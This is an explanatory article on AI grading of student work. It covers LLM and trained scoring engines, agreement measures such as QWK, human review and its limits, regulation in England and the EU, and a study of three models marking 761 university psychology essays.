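# Human review of AI grading and feedback: why it is required and whether it catches errors

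## How AI grades student work and where a person can check it

AI grading is the use of software to score students' work, comment on it, or both. Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade this way because the program only compares each answer with a key. Essays, proofs and short written answers are harder because two good answers may share almost no words. Researchers built the first essay-scoring programs in the 1960s, and a large admissions test was using one by the end of the 1990s. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to read a passage and reply to it in ordinary language, later made AI grading available to any teacher with a chatbot.

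All these programs make mistakes. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can check, change or reject the program's output before it counts. Regulators and universities often require one. The term covers both a teacher who marks every essay before seeing the program's mark and a supervisor who glances at one script in fifty. Judging how much protection either of them gives requires knowing how the program arrives at a score and what would make that score wrong.

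### How an LLM grader works

An LLM grader is a general-purpose model that receives instructions (the prompt), a rubric with the criteria and point levels, and the student's answer, and continues the text with a score and a comment. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, which came out of a project on essay marking at three British universities, describes prompts with different amounts of detail. The simplest told the model only that it was an experienced examiner at a named university, marking an undergraduate assignment. The most detailed added the marking rubric, the expected spread of marks, and a request to justify parts of the evaluation before giving a mark. That order matters because an LLM writes its reply piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it, so its reasons can influence the mark only if they come first.

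*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) describes a fuller procedure for a university exam. Software first splits the instructor's rubric into single criteria, each with a maximum number of points and a list of common errors. It builds a prompt from these and sends it to the model with one student's answer. The model returns a score, the evidence for each criterion, a comment for the student and an estimate of confidence, and ordinary code keeps the points within their limits. A further pass compares answers in small random groups, picks out similar reasoning that earned different marks, and puts these cases in a queue for the instructor, who approves, revises or rejects them. Sapkota and Murshed tested the scores, but the further pass and the queue are so far only a design.

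Their test shows how much the prompt affects AI grading. Six model configurations graded the same exam answers from about 28 students twice, once with a strict prompt and once with a prompt that was generous with partial credit. Every configuration came closer to the human marks with the generous prompt. For ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking, the average gap on the exam total shrank from 15.96 points to 11.25.

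In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson (2026) warns that giving a model a mark scheme does not make the scheme part of the model. The same answer may get a different mark on another run, and even experts can't readily explain why an answer got its mark.

### How a trained scoring engine differs

To build an automated scoring engine, people first score a large batch of answers, usually to a single question. Developers then fit a statistical model that predicts those scores from features of the text. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to Project Essay Grade of 1966, which predicted a rater's score from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation.

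Texas uses an automated engine to score writing on its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state gathered 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, and the engine learned from them which characteristics go with which score. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical account of the reading and writing tests, reports that the engine measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and other signs of writing quality, along with features that reflect meaning. Each essay gets one score for ideas and one for conventions such as grammar and punctuation. For each of these, the state's contractor trains one model to predict the first human reader's score and another to predict the second reader's, then combines the two. The engine doesn't use the rubric directly,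 so its scores reflect the rubric only through the human scores it was trained on.

This kind of engine gives the same answer the same score every time, but it can pick up the biases of the people whose marks it imitates. It can also usually grade only the questions it was trained on, which is a problem for exam boards that set new questions every year. A prompted LLM can grade new questions, but it may give the same answer different scores on different runs, and it carries over any biases in its training text. Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a language model further on human-marked answers.

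The problems with state exams in Massachusetts and Texas involved trained engines, not LLM graders, so they are better evidence about human checks than about LLM errors. The same kind of reviewer has to catch a wrong score from either system, but an LLM can also make errors that an engine without written comments can't, such as commenting on a mistake the student never made.

### Comparing a machine's marks with a person's

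Researchers judge an AI grader by comparing its scores with a person's for the same answers. Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two scores are identical. Adjacent agreement also counts scores that differ by one point, and *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) reports both. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses two forms of the average difference between the scores. The signed average shows whether the machine is lenient or harsh overall, while the absolute average, which ignores plus and minus signs, shows how large the typical miss is. If a machine gives half the class two points too many and the other half two points too few, the signed average is zero even though every score is off by two points.

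Most studies of LLM essay scoring rely on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck, and it counts a miss of two points four times as heavily as a miss of one:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that the person scored i and the machine scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine's scores were shuffled at random among the answers, and k is the number of score levels. QWK is 1 when the scores are identical, about 0 when the machine's scores are shuffled, and negative when the scores agree less than they would by chance.

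Suppose a teacher scores ten essays from 1 to 4 and gives them 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Machine A gives the same scores except that it swaps one 2 with one 3. Its squared misses add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Randomly shuffling its scores would give a total of 21 on average, so its QWK is 1 − 2/21, or 0.90. (The divisor (k − 1)² is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.) Machine B also matches the teacher on eight essays, but it swaps a 1 with a 4. Its squared misses add up to 9 + 9 = 18, so its QWK is 1 − 18/21, or 0.14. The table adds two more machines.

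| Machine | What it does to the teacher's scores | Exact agreement | Average size of miss | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swaps one 2 with one 3 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| B | Swaps one 1 with one 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| C | Raises both 1s to 2, lowers both 4s to 3 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| D | Gives every essay a 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.00 |

Machine C is never off by more than a point and is neither lenient nor harsh on average, but it marks down all of the best essays and marks up all of the weakest, a pattern called score compression. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* reports that operational testing generally treats a QWK above 0.70 as acceptable and one above 0.80 as strong, so Machine C falls just short of acceptable.

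A single figure can therefore leave out a lot, and correlation leaves out more because it only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A machine that scores every essay one point below the teacher has a perfect correlation with the teacher and an exact agreement of zero. In the mathematics exam, the generous prompt brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores closer to the human totals, but their correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.34. QWK can be low even when agreement is high, if most essays deserve the same score. If nine essays in ten deserve a 3 and one deserves a 2, a machine that gives every essay a 3 agrees with the teacher 90 percent of the time but has a QWK of 0, the same as Machine D, which graded much worse. *Exposía* (2026), a paper on assessing academic writing, reports agreement without the correction for chance for this reason.

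Across 65 studies, Li and colleagues found that agreement between LLMs and human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Because the range is so wide, a good result for one model on one set of essays is weak evidence that it will grade the next set well.

### Human markers also disagree

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of 890 quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) values for children's short answers, in effect treats agreement with human raters as a measure of accuracy. This works only to the extent that the human scores are right, and human markers disagree with each other more than most students probably suspect.

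In Texas in spring 2024, two trained people read each essay in a random sample. They gave the same 0-to-3 score for ideas to between 60 and 69 percent of essays, depending on the grade level, with a QWK between 0.73 and 0.84. On one-point questions that asked students to rewrite a sentence correctly, two readers matched 90 to 97 percent of the time. The readers were adequately trained, but the rubric for ideas leaves far more to judgement.

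Schools in England can ask an exam board to review a mark, and the board changes it if it finds an error, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). After the summer 2025 exams, reviewers found marking errors in 198,880 of the 513,045 exam components they looked at, or 38.8 percent, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*. Schools choose which papers to query, and they pick the ones they have doubts about, so the rate for all papers is surely lower. But The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* (August 2026) covers research that attributes nearly 40,000 resits to who marked the paper. A comment piece in FE Week estimated that, in an earlier group of pupils who had just missed a pass, about 39 percent had a different grade from the one a senior examiner would have given, half of them too low and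 half too high.

A wrong mark is easier to identify for a short factual answer than for an essay. If the question asks for the gas that supports combustion and the student answers "oxygen", there is a correct mark. For an essay, Williamson notes, there may be a range of legitimate marks, and the "definitive" one is simply the mark of the most senior examiner. A human mark is therefore a benchmark rather than the truth, and a machine that matches a reader more often than a second reader does is not necessarily the better judge. One of the two Texas models matched its human reader on 64 to 74 percent of the ideas scores, somewhat above the rate for two people, but it had learned to predict those same readers' scores.

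When a reviewer changes a machine's score from 2 to 3, the change may correct an error or may reflect the ordinary disagreement between any two readers. A count of changed scores therefore does not show how many errors human review catches.

Machine errors may be worse than human ones. Hundreds of human markers err in different directions, so much of the error cancels out over several papers. But if a single program marks all the papers and undervalues a certain kind of answer, it will do so every time.

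### From two readers to one reader and a machine

Testing organisations dealt with disagreement over scores by paying for more readers. On the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), the entrance test for business schools, two people scored each essay, and a third scored it if their scores differed by more than one point. The Daily Pennsylvanian (1999) reported that e-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service, then replaced one of the two readers. If the person's and the program's scores differed by more than one point on the six-point scale, another person scored the essay.

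The machine had a smaller role in the Graduate Record Examination, which is used for entry to other graduate programmes. Under the "check score" model that Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe, one person scores the essay and e-rater's score is used only for comparison. If the two scores are close enough, the human score stands. If not, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

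Texas reversed the order: its engine scores every answer first, and at least a quarter of the answers then go to people. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) likens the human score to that of a second reader. The comparison is fair for monitoring the engine but less so for the individual student, because a person read every essay on the GMAT, whereas in Texas in spring 2024 the engine alone scored about 72 percent of the reading and writing answers.

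### The points at which a person can check

A human checker's effectiveness depends on both the capture rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that reach the checker, and the correction rate, which is the share of those errors that the checker corrects.

A person can influence AI grading before it starts by writing the rubric. University of Georgia researchers had Mixtral, an older LLM, score middle-school science answers. It was right 33.5 percent of the time without a human-made rubric and just over 50 percent with one. Without the rubric, it treated keywords as evidence of understanding. For example, a student who mentioned a rise in temperature got credit for knowing that particles then move faster. A good rubric prevents some of these errors but does not catch those that remain.

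A person can also mark first, without seeing the machine's score, and look again only where the two scores differ. The Graduate Record Examination worked like this, and OPRAISE lists a similar arrangement under quality assurance of human marking. The method keeps the person's judgement independent, but it saves little labour and misses errors that the person and the machine share.

The reverse is much more common in classrooms, where the machine marks and a teacher reviews every score. In theory, the capture rate is 100 percent. But Williamson sees no gain in efficiency if the reviewer does this properly, and warns of two dangers, anchoring and uncritical review.

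Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their own judgement towards it, whoever supplied the number. A teacher who would have given an essay 55 may settle on 62 after seeing a 68, even if they read every line carefully.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Here the teacher lets the 68 stand because the program is usually right, perhaps without reading the essay to the end. OPRAISE names work pressure as one possible cause of this bias in markers.

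Checking a sample takes far less work than checking every essay. Human examiners are checked this way too. *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, Ofqual's guide for the public, explains that examiners who mark on paper send samples to a more senior colleague, who can have them stopped from marking. A sample often reveals a fault but doesn't correct the essays outside it. Suppose a fault spoils twenty essays among many thousands and people reread a random tenth. The chance of finding at least one of the twenty is about 88 percent, but on average people find only two. The other eighteen stay wrong unless somebody looks for them, so without a wider search the check mostly helps the students in the sample. The Texas agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine's scores differ too much from human scores, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers.

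Routing, or sending people only the answers that look doubtful, is meant to raise the capture rate without having people read every answer. Texas routes the tenth of answers on which the engine's confidence is lowest, along with some that look unusual. It withholds the engine's score from the human scorers so that the score can't influence theirs. Routing by confidence misses any error the engine makes with high confidence, so it depends on how accurate the confidence value is. That value is itself a prediction, from a statistical model that has learned when the engine's score tends to match the final human one. Confidence is even less reliable with LLMs because, as Williamson points out, it may not reflect how accurate they are.

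A person can check a score one last time on appeal. In Texas, a parent who doubts a score has to go through the school district, whose testing staff can request a human rescore for a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. In England, too, the school or college has to make the request, not the student. The reviewer looks at a single answer afresh, with a reason to look for errors. But this happens only if somebody suspects an error, knows the procedure and will risk the fee, and hardly anyone appeals a score that is too high.

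## What regulators and schools require of human review, and why

As of December 2026, exam boards in England may not use AI alone to decide a student's mark. The European Union has passed more detailed rules on human oversight of AI grading, but they don't apply until December 2027. Data protection law already limits some fully automated decisions. None of these rules makes clear how much work a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

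### England: a person has to judge the work

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) to confirm that using AI as the only marker of students' work breaks its rules. In a later policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It was also being cautious, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year.

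Ofqual's rules require human judgement because they define an assessor as "a person" who marks work or reviews marking, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. AI-only marking would therefore break the rules even if a model became more accurate than any examiner, unless Ofqual changed the definition. Gateway, an awarding organisation, also applies this ban to work that schools and colleges mark for it. In July 2026 Ofqual added more about innovation and growth to its policy paper, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

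The position is less clear when AI marks first and a person checks the marks. The 2024 paper rules out AI as a "sole marker", but Williamson at one point describes the ban as covering a "sole or primary marker". If an examiner approves AI marks one by one, the AI is no longer the sole marker, but it is arguably still the primary one. Williamson's working paper can't settle this because it explores principles rather than setting rules. It also leaves open whether it counts as human review when experts monitor the statistics of AI marks without reading any answers.

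Rubber-stamping a machine's decision probably shouldn't count as human review. Williamson cites a legal argument that if a person puts a machine's decision into effect without challenging it, perhaps on an employer's instructions, the machine has still made the decision.

Ofqual is much more open to AI that checks human marking. For any use beyond that, Williamson wants evidence from the particular qualification that shows more than agreement with human marks, because a program can give the same marks as a person while rewarding different things.

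### The EU: strict duties that don't apply yet

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those meant to evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page explains that this is because AI in education can determine the course of someone's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps the student improve. A system that scores quizzes is high-risk if the scores count towards a final grade, even if it only proposes them to a teacher. A tool that corrects a learner's pronunciation is not high-risk as long as teachers don't use its output for grades. A learning assistant that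 reports on each student's progress becomes high-risk when teachers use the reports for end-of-term grades. Schools may therefore make a tool high-risk without noticing, since the software itself hasn't changed.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a grading system from the high-risk class. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) says the same of software that only supports a recruiter. However, the Commission's draft guidelines would exempt a program that looks through teachers' past grading for odd patterns and refers them to a person. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

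*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that makes it, to enable effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identifications, so one reviewer is enough for a grade.

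Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A software company that puts a warning on the screen can't stop a school from giving one teacher 200 scripts to check in an evening. The Act does require the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to these provisions, argues that authority is most often missing, because overseers don't really have it if a manager treats each override as an exception to investigate.

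Enforcement will be difficult too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can see whether the software has an override button, but will find it much harder to tell whether teachers use it when they should.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 29 June the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amendments are now in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind. A European university that uses AI to grade exams this winter doesn't yet have to meet Article 14.

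### Data protection law and the United States

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The European Commission says that AI systems in education "may" make decisions of this kind. Presumably, failing a degree would be significant enough to qualify, but a practice quiz grade would not.

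EU data protection law restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an AI's proposed mark might be an automated decision if teachers nearly always accept it, although the case wasn't about education. Britain has since changed its own version of the law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act permits more automated decisions than before but keeps the right to contest them and to have a person intervene.

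The United States has no comparable national rule for grading because states and school districts run the schools. In 2023 the US Department of Education published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, whose first, non-binding recommendation was to keep "humans in the loop". Texas later let its scoring engine grade most written answers without a human scorer, which Ofqual would not have allowed in England.

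### The argument for human review

The simplest reason for human review is that AI graders make mistakes that a person would catch. Williamson cites research in which scoring programs built on a language model gave too much credit to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language. Errors that repeatedly disadvantage one kind of student are especially damaging. Williamson reports the argument that the public tolerates random marking errors better than bias, because exams are supposed to distribute opportunities without nepotism or bribery.

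A teacher may also know things about the student and the course that aren't in the prompt. If a student uses an unusual method in a proof, the teacher may remember teaching it last week. If an essay is much weaker than the student's earlier work, the teacher can ask what happened. This reason for human review is strongest for classroom feedback and doesn't really apply to national exams, where Ofqual requires examiners to apply the criteria the same way to every student, so knowing the student would make grading less fair.

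Someone also has to be accountable for the grade. A student who fails is entitled to ask why, and needs a reply from someone with the power to change the mark. An LLM can produce a fluent explanation, but Williamson warns that the explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at the mark. Human markers may not be able to fully explain their decisions either, but Williamson argues that they work within an institution that uses training, common standards and monitoring to limit individual failings.

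Finally, students expect a person to read their work. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, wrote in Tes that students legitimately expect trained examiners to apply expert judgement to their exam answers. Such expectations come from promises or established practice, so they may weaken as AI marking spreads. But the expectation has some merit apart from custom. Williamson quotes researchers who ask what happens to students' writing when students know their reader can't understand or react to it.

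Some of these reasons hold even if the reviewer is bad at finding errors. If a teacher reads an essay carefully but misses a wrong mark, the student has still had a human reader and has someone to complain to. Human review could therefore be worth requiring even if it corrected few marks, though regulators couldn't then rely on it to make AI grading accurate.

### What the argument assumes

Review can improve grades only if the reviewer notices the errors. Williamson points out that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it. This is particularly likely when most of the work is correct and the checker can skip the thinking that the original task required. Both are true of a teacher checking mostly sensible AI marks. So a more accurate AI grader may be harder to supervise, because the reviewer sees fewer errors and has less reason to keep looking.

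The reviewer must also be willing to overrule the AI. Teachers may think its mark is more accurate than their own, or may not want to defend a different mark to their head of department. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes a Greek experiment in which teachers were less likely to correct an overly harsh mark when they believed it came from an AI.

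Time is another consideration. A lecturer who normally spends 15 minutes on each of 120 essays would need 30 hours to mark them. If the lecturer instead spent three minutes an essay checking an AI's mark, the work would take six hours, but much of the 24 hours saved would have been spent reading and thinking about the essays. The saving is easier to defend if it comes from writing comments. If typing feedback takes five of the 15 minutes, AI drafts could save up to ten hours, less the time needed to check them, and the lecturer would still read every essay in full.

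The last assumption is that the reviewer is no more biased or careless than the machine. A reviewer can turn a right mark into a wrong one. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 marks, of which 100 are wrong. A teacher reviews them all and corrects half of the wrong ones, but also spoils 5 percent of the 900 right ones. That leaves 50 errors from the AI and adds 45 from the teacher, so 95 marks are still wrong. If the teacher spoiled 6 percent, 104 would be wrong, which is more than before the review. If p is the share of AI marks that are wrong, r the share of those that the reviewer corrects and s the share of right marks that the reviewer spoils, reviewing every mark reduces the number of errors only when pr > (1 − p)s. The reviewer therefore has to be more careful when the AI is more accurate. This count treats all errors as equal, and a review that fixed large errors while adding small ones might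 still be worthwhile.

### Does an AI's mark count as academic judgement?

British universities have a further reason to keep a person involved. In England and Wales, students can complain about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. Courts also decline to decide what mark a student deserves. In the Wonkhe article, Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose this protection if they let AI mark.

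The OIA defines academic judgement as judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, so a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can look into the facts of a case and the fairness of the procedure. A student therefore can't argue before the OIA that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58, but can argue that no expert ever formed a view of the essay. Dickinson argues that who or what decided the mark is a question of fact.

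In a related complaint to the OIA, a business student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA accepted that the marker's description of the marking could count for more than the output of an AI-detection tool. This doesn't settle what would happen if the marker said that an AI had proposed the mark and they had approved it.

A university would be in the strongest position if the academic marked the essay before seeing the AI's score. An academic who reads the whole essay with the AI's score in view has probably still exercised judgement, though the score may have influenced it. If the academic approves a list of marks without opening the essays, there seems to be no expert opinion for the law to protect. On Williamson's account, the AI can't supply one, because no current AI system exercises academic judgement.

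For some assessments, a university can reasonably say that its academics exercised their judgement when they wrote the rubric. Williamson notes that in a multiple-choice test, the academic judgement goes into the questions and the answer key, and anyone can do the marking. Marking an essay takes further judgement, because the marker must decide whether it meets a criterion such as "a well-supported argument".

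If universities did lose the protection, students might benefit because the OIA could examine how a university had reached its marks, though the marks wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

### Does review protect students or shift the blame?

Critics of mandatory review think it can make teachers responsible for a system they don't control. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works and that the policy creates "moral crumple zones". The term, which refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash, describes people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

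The awarding organisation NCFE lets assessors use AI as an aid but holds them "fully accountable" for the marks and feedback (*Using AI to assist marking and feedback*). That is reasonable if assessors choose the tool and have time to read the work. But if a college buys the tool and cuts marking hours because of it, the rule holds assessors responsible for the college's decision.

Defenders of human review can dispute the claim about evidence. Williamson quotes a literature review that found "ample support" for keeping people in AI-supported decisions, although that research covers many kinds of decision besides grading. The industry has not asked to drop the requirement either. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* calls human oversight "fundamental", but notes that tired and inconsistent human markers also need checks. Dropping the requirement would also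 mean that students lose a reader who could correct a mark before it counted.

The critics are right that naming a responsible teacher doesn't by itself make grades more accurate, but this is a better argument for changing how review works than for abolishing it. The forum essay itself cites a proposal by the researcher Ben Green to move from human oversight to institutional oversight, in which an organisation would have to justify an algorithm and show that people can oversee it effectively before using it. A school could test its teachers' oversight in a trial, before any student's grade depended on the system, by planting wrong marks among the AI's scores and counting how many the teachers corrected.

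## The Cambridge-led test of three AI models on 761 university essays

Reviewers of AI marks need to know what kind of errors to expect. For university essays, much of the evidence comes from OPRAISE, a Cambridge-led project that published its report in May 2026. The team's fuller analysis in October, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), confirmed most of the report but corrected one of its main findings.

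### The test and its results

For the test, 125 psychology undergraduates at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan volunteered 761 coursework and exam essays from 2022 to 2025. University staff had already marked them all out of 100 in the usual way. In March 2026 the team had three models mark them again: Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. The team tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays and kept the best one for the main test.

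Longer instructions did not always make the models more accurate. The university's full rubric improved none of them and raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Telling the models how marks are usually distributed cut Claude's and Gemini's errors by about half a point. Adding a warning against bunching marks in the middle improved none of them and made Claude slightly worse.

The table shows how the three models' combined marks compared with the official ones.

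| University | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

In British degrees, a First usually starts at 70 marks, an upper second (2:1) at 60, a lower second (2:2) at 50 and a Third at 40. An average difference of 8.3 marks is therefore most of the ten-mark width of a class. All three QWK values are below the usual threshold of 0.70, but human examiners might not reach it either. In an older study of British psychology degrees, the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. The best single model reached 0.67 at Cambridge, which is within that range, but 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, which are slightly below it.

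It isn't clear why the universities differed so much. The University of Cambridge's press announcement, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, reports that the researchers suspected the range of grades, which it describes as narrowest at Cambridge. The October analysis doesn't support this. Nottingham had the narrowest range, and the mix of grades explained only about 12 percent of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Even for essays that examiners had marked in the 60s, the average error was 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan. The Cambridge students had written in exam halls and the Manchester Metropolitan students had submitted coursework, but the type of work didn't predict the size of the error within a university. To know how well a model would mark its essays, a university will have to test the model on them.

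### Score compression

All three models gave too many middling marks. OPRAISE measured this by dividing the standard deviation of each model's marks by that of the examiners' marks, so a ratio of 1 means an equal spread. The ratios ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. At 0.47, a 20-point spread in the examiners' marks shrinks to about 9 points.

Corsi and colleagues give the average error of the combined marks at each level:

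| Examiners' mark | Average error of the AI mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When the examiners' marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. This gap is smaller than the models' narrow spread of marks alone would produce, because the models also ranked the essays differently from the examiners.

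Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. The highest marks in any set include some that were generous and the lowest include some that were harsh, so a second marker will on average give the top essays less and the bottom essays more. But even if a second examiner used the same spread of marks and the correlation with the first was only 0.47, the bottom of the published range, a 10-point difference would shrink to 4.7 points, which is still much more than the models preserved.

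The team tried to correct the marks by shifting them and stretching them out again. Adding 3.9 points to every Claude mark reduced the average miss from 7.39 points to 6.71. Also stretching the marks to match the human spread improved Claude's QWK from 0.46 to 0.49, but the average miss rose to 7.58, because stretching enlarges the errors as much as the real differences between essays.

### Sensitivity to length and style

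In its May report, OPRAISE found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences and used a wider vocabulary. It described the links between these features and the human marks as "broadly negligible". In its press announcement, the university accused AI of rewarding "style over substance".

This charge seems too strong in light of the October analysis, which covered 33 writing features. Length and rich vocabulary also predicted the examiners' marks, and length did so about as strongly as it predicted the AI marks. Only sentence complexity was linked to the AI marks but not the human marks. The AI marks did depend more on such features overall. The features and the student's university together explained 38.5 percent of the variation in the combined AI marks, compared with 11.1 percent for the human marks. Averaging the three models' marks exaggerates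 the contrast because it removes random variation, but the figure for each model alone was still at least 32 percent.

These are correlations, so they don't show that complex sentences caused the higher marks. Students who argue well may also write more complex sentences. Separating the effects of style and argument would require an experiment that changes an essay's style but keeps its content.

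### Why consistent marks can still be wrong

When the team had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 percent of the time, Claude 98 percent and GPT-5.4 84 percent. The models agreed with one another much more than with the examiners. At least two of the three chose the same degree class for over 99 percent of essays, but all three agreed on only 56 percent.

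Having a model mark the same essay again tests only for random error. If the model undervalues an essay the first time, it will probably do so again.

Agreement between different models is weaker evidence that a mark is right when the models tend to make the same errors. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63.4 percent of essays, compared with the 18.8 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be the examiner's, since three accurate models would all differ from a wrong human mark in the same direction. But examiner error can't easily explain why Gemini compressed its marks so severely. The models also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the examiners.

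Because the models made similar errors, averaging their marks did not reliably improve on the best single model at any of the three universities. A lecturer who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's mark will often get the same mistake confirmed.

### What a reviewer would have to catch

A compressed mark rarely looks obviously wrong. If the examiners gave an essay 72, for example, an AI following the pattern above might give it about 63, a respectable 2:1. The reviewer would have to read the essay properly and form an independent opinion to see that it is a First. Even then, anchoring on the 63 could pull the reviewer's mark below 70, and the student would lose the First.

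OPRAISE correctly warns that AI is least accurate at the boundaries between a First and a 2:1 and between a pass and a fail, but the models did best near 60, the boundary between a 2:2 and a 2:1. Reviewing only the AI marks close to a boundary would also be a mistake. The essay in the example has an AI mark of 63, so a reviewer who checked only marks from 68 to 72 would miss it.

Compression is easier to see across the whole set of marks. If a department normally awards Firsts to a quarter of its essays and the AI awards hardly any, something is wrong. But the distribution doesn't show which essays deserved a First, and reviewing only the AI's highest-marked essays will miss some of them because the AI's ordering is also unreliable. The team also asked the models how confident they were in each mark, but found the answers uninformative.

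### The focus groups and the uses the team accepts

The project also held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. The press announcement has "many students", although only 11 took part. Participants described assessment as part of a "social contract" in which staff take students' thinking seriously. They tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human markers, but were less forgiving of variation in AI.

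They found it hard to tell human feedback from AI feedback of the same length, so their attachment to human marking seems to depend less on the quality of the comments than on knowing that a person has read the work. Without a length limit, the AI wrote three to eight times as much as the human markers, who averaged 100 to 200 words.

The team accepts AI as a second marker, with a human review when the marks disagree, and as an assistant that sorts essays for attention or expands a marker's brief notes. The team would let AI mark everything, with people checking a sample, only once the models improve. Nobody the team consulted endorsed AI as the sole marker, and its advisory board wanted people to keep the final say over every mark.

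Even the second-marker arrangement could take a lot of work. If a university reviewed every essay for which the AI and the examiner chose different degree classes, Cambridge would review 37 percent of its essays and Manchester Metropolitan 65 percent, based on the table above. Many of these would be very good or very weak essays that the examiner had marked correctly but the AI had marked too close to the middle. Reviewing only larger disagreements would reduce the work but miss more of the examiners' own errors.

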